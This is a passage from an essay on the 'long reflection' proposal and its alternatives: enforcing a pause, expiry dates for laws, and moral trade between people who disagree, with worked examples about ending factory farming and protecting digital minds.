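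Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that making humanity safe before the reflection may require settling questions the reflection is supposed to examine. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for instance, might require a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is such a question. *Long reflection*, an online encyclopaedia entry, concludes from this that securing survival and keeping options open are in tension throughout, so it may make no sense to treat them as separate stages.

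Stocker also points out that the first group to break the pause could claim the galaxy, so groups that expect a breach have more reason to go first. Suppose that 100 groups can launch ships to the stars, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The pause then has about a 90% chance of lasting one year, a 37% chance of lasting ten, and a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a century. If only three groups can launch ships, the pause has a 74% chance of lasting a century, but almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people to the pause. If he is right, the long reflection would require guardian rule now to avoid guardian rule over the future.

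A defender of the pause might answer that Hanson minds less about losing control of the future. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* argues that the real disagreement is about values, since Hanson does not object to a future containing little of what people now care about. This difference in values may explain why he is relaxed about change, but it does not make the pause easier to enforce.

Powerful computers might shorten the reflection, perhaps to a few days, which would make the pause far easier to keep. Stocker replies that building such a machine would itself be a momentous step. People would also have to accept its conclusions. A coalition that wanted cheap eggs could read the machine's proof that hens matter and still adopt its own draft.

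Waiting also has downsides. A reflection of 10,000 years would last about 500 generations, and Stocker asks why any of them should give up their own interests for people so remote. The harm to animals could be much larger. According to Forethought, humans slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals from factory farms in 2025. At that rate, 700 trillion would be slaughtered during the reflection. MacAskill suggests fixing the worst present problems along the way, but that will include factory farming only if people already care about it.

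Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that the pause would be available when it mattered. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. The greater danger is that things go wrong by accident before such people are in charge, and a plan that relies on their future wisdom would help less in that case.

### Expiry dates and shorter lists

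Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. This suggests more modest arrangements, which would be easier to enforce.

| | What it stops | Who enforces it | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Every choice that would settle the far future | Something close to a world government | Broad agreement about values | It may never end |
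| Ban on listed acts | A few acts, such as launching ships to other stars | The states able to perform them | A review date or repeal | It misses gradual change |
| Expiry dates | Nothing, but laws lapse unless legislators renew them | Ordinary legislatures and courts | Each renewal vote | Good laws lapse too |

The ban on commercial whaling shows how a limited pause can work without a world government. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force. Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never had. The countries that disagreed most could still avoid it. Norway lodged an objection and kept hunting, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

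Whales can survive a few countries breaking the rules, but a single launch is enough to defeat a ban on settling the stars. The enforcer of such a ban would therefore need real power over rocket sites, but not over the whole of society. The whaling ban also supports part of Hanson's worry, because it shows that a pause that continues until a large majority ends it can last much longer than planned. Animal lovers may be glad the whaling ban has lasted, but a similar delay in space settlement could keep people on a dying planet.

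The assembly could put an expiry date on the clause classing animals and digital workers as property, so that it lapses after twenty years unless a majority of settlers renews it. If laws often survive through inattention, as Freitas-Groff's study suggests, a renewal vote would at least make the settlers think about this one. By then they might also know more about whether the digital workers feel anything. But renewal could easily become a formality if the only objectors cannot vote.

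Expiry dates are worse for laws that protect moral patients. If a cage ban has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal vote, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five. The assembly could put expiry dates on harmful clauses and leave protective ones alone, but it would need to agree on which clauses were harmful and which were protective.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* would move the pause earlier, arguing that humans are too flawed to build powerful AI until a long process has corrected faults such as poor strategic judgement and the lack of a workable moral theory. This would answer Gloor's objection better than the original proposal does, but it would forbid something that many companies and governments badly want. An article in Prospect prefers a milder idea of MacAskill's, which needs no pause. Society would protect open debate and encourage moral exploration so that better views could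 win over time. This is hard to object to, but it would not stop the coalition from launching its ships immediately.

### Trading with people who disagree

Persuasion and delay both aim at agreement, but bargaining needs much less of it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria wants to reduce animal suffering and Paul wants to reduce poverty. Paul does not think animals matter, but would find it easy to give up meat. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to help the poor. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

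People do make such deals. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes one with a vegan friend who missed cheese. Kaufman sometimes passes up meat, and the friend may then eat some cheese.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think bargains of this kind are the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what it could. They do not expect everyone to agree about ethics, even after long reflection. Nearly everyone now wants health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, but people who have plenty of both may find that their purposes differ. Differences that are slight now could become large as people pursue those purposes further.

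A partial agreement might be enough. Suppose most people want a familiar kind of good life and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought says the minority might be as small as one person in a million. Advanced AI could help by drafting unbreakable contracts and finding deals that people would miss. These contracts would also be a form of lock-in, so digital minds left out of a bargain might be excluded permanently.

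### Buying an end to factory farming

An invented example shows how this could work for animals. A country has ten million adults. Half a million care greatly about animal suffering, and each would pay up to £5,000 a year to end factory farming. The other 9.5 million do not care about animals, but each would want £200 a year to compensate for higher food prices. In a referendum, abolition would lose by 95% to 5%.

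However, the minority can afford to buy it. Compensating the majority costs £1.9 billion a year, and the minority would pay up to £2.5 billion. If they settle on £2.2 billion, each campaigner pays £4,400 and everyone else receives about £232. Both sides prefer this to the referendum result, and it doesn't require a guardian to overrule anyone.

If the majority wanted £300 each, the price would be £2.85 billion and the deal would fail. The campaigners could still buy something smaller, such as a ban on cages. If the ban cost each member of the majority £20 a year, the price would be £190 million a year, or £380 per campaigner.

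The bargain might become easier in a much richer future. Suppose the minority owns 5% of the star systems that people can reach, and hands over four-fifths of them in return for a ban on animal farming everywhere. The majority's share rises from 95% to 99%. If they could grow meat without animals, they would probably think that a good trade. But the deal would be much harder if the majority wanted as many stars as possible and also insisted on farming animals there. Forethought thinks that gains from trade shrink when both sides have goals that absorb unlimited resources. We also can't rely on the rich to become generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

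In practice, half a million people would struggle to act together. The farms would close whether or not any one campaigner paid, so each would be tempted to leave the paying to others. Ord thinks the best-known moral trades happen in legislatures, where a small party that holds the balance of power supports the government's bills in return for a policy it cares about. In the settlement assembly, the thirty worried members could likewise back the coalition's plan for mining rights if the coalition dropped the clause about property. The coalition would lose little, since it never cared much about the clause.

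Ord identifies two kinds of trust that such deals need. Victoria must believe that Paul is keeping his promise. She can check this, or each of them can put down a deposit that the other keeps after a breach. She must also believe that he would not have given up meat anyway, which is much harder to establish because even Paul may not know. A coalition that had already decided to drop the property clause could pretend to want it and ask the thirty for something in return for dropping it.

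Some people will object to paying wrongdoers to stop. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament gave the slave owners £20 million and the people they had enslaved nothing. The payment made abolition easier to pass, which is a strong argument for it, but it compensated the wrong side. The hens in the example would at least be freed from cages, but the £2.2 billion would go entirely to humans.

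### When there is nothing to trade

In all of these cases, the hens' interests counted only because half a million people who had money cared about them and bargained on their behalf. One billionaire who loved hens could achieve more than a million poor people who loved them just as much. If nobody with resources cares about digital workers, no trade will help them, and the thirty members might even give up the workers' interests to get a better deal for the hens. Ord accepts that a trade guarantees improvement only as judged by those who make it, though he expects trades will usually leave outsiders better off too.

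MacAskill has suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. Hens and digital minds would get no share. A constitution could give them shares by setting up a trust for each group, with a proxy who could spend its resources but could not vote on the settlers' taxes. The proxy might buy land for hens or pay farmers to change their practices. Whoever chose the proxy would still face the difficulty of deciding what hens want, but a bad bargain would waste the trust's money without taking away anyone's equal say.

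Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose a company with no interest in eggs hears about the campaigners' £2.2 billion and threatens to build battery farms for a billion hens unless they pay it £500 million. If they pay, they have less to spend on animals. If they refuse and the company carries out the threat, a billion hens that would otherwise never have existed will suffer. Either way, the campaigners would rather the company had never known that they cared about hens.

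Unlike this company, an ordinary egg farmer would have kept hens even if nobody minded. But an outsider may be unable to tell the two apart, which is the problem of trust again. Ord notes that someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He thinks such incentives are unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, since people could stop making offers. That reply does not cover threats, because the company only needs to know what the campaigners fear and can make a threat without any offer from them.

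Forethought regards threats as a major danger. On many moral views, suffering counts for more than happiness, and it may take fewer resources to produce, so a future could lose most of its value even if people used only a small share of its resources to carry out threats. Laws against extortion would help, though Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would accept them or that they would last. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future, if we survive, will achieve on average only 5% to 10% of its possible value, even allowing for trade.

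Concentrated power can prevent bargaining from starting. Suppose 5% of people care greatly about animals and nine rulers take power. If the rulers are as likely to care as anyone else, the chance that none of them does is about 63%, and then no one in power would bargain for the hens. If power were instead spread across the country of ten million, about half a million of the people sharing it would care. Even someone who expects most people to be indifferent therefore has a reason to spread power widely.

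A majority can also block trade by banning what a minority values. MacAskill gives the example of MDMA, a drug that most rich countries ban even though some people might consider the experience among the best that money can buy. In 2024, Florida and Alabama did something similar to people who care about animals by banning the sale of meat grown from cells without slaughter. Such meat could lower the cost to everyone of ending factory farming.

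Yet the laws that have done most for hens are also bans imposed by majorities. A constitution that stopped majorities from forbidding what a minority values would protect battery cages as well as cell-grown meat. Anyone who objected to the cages would have to pay farmers to stop using them.
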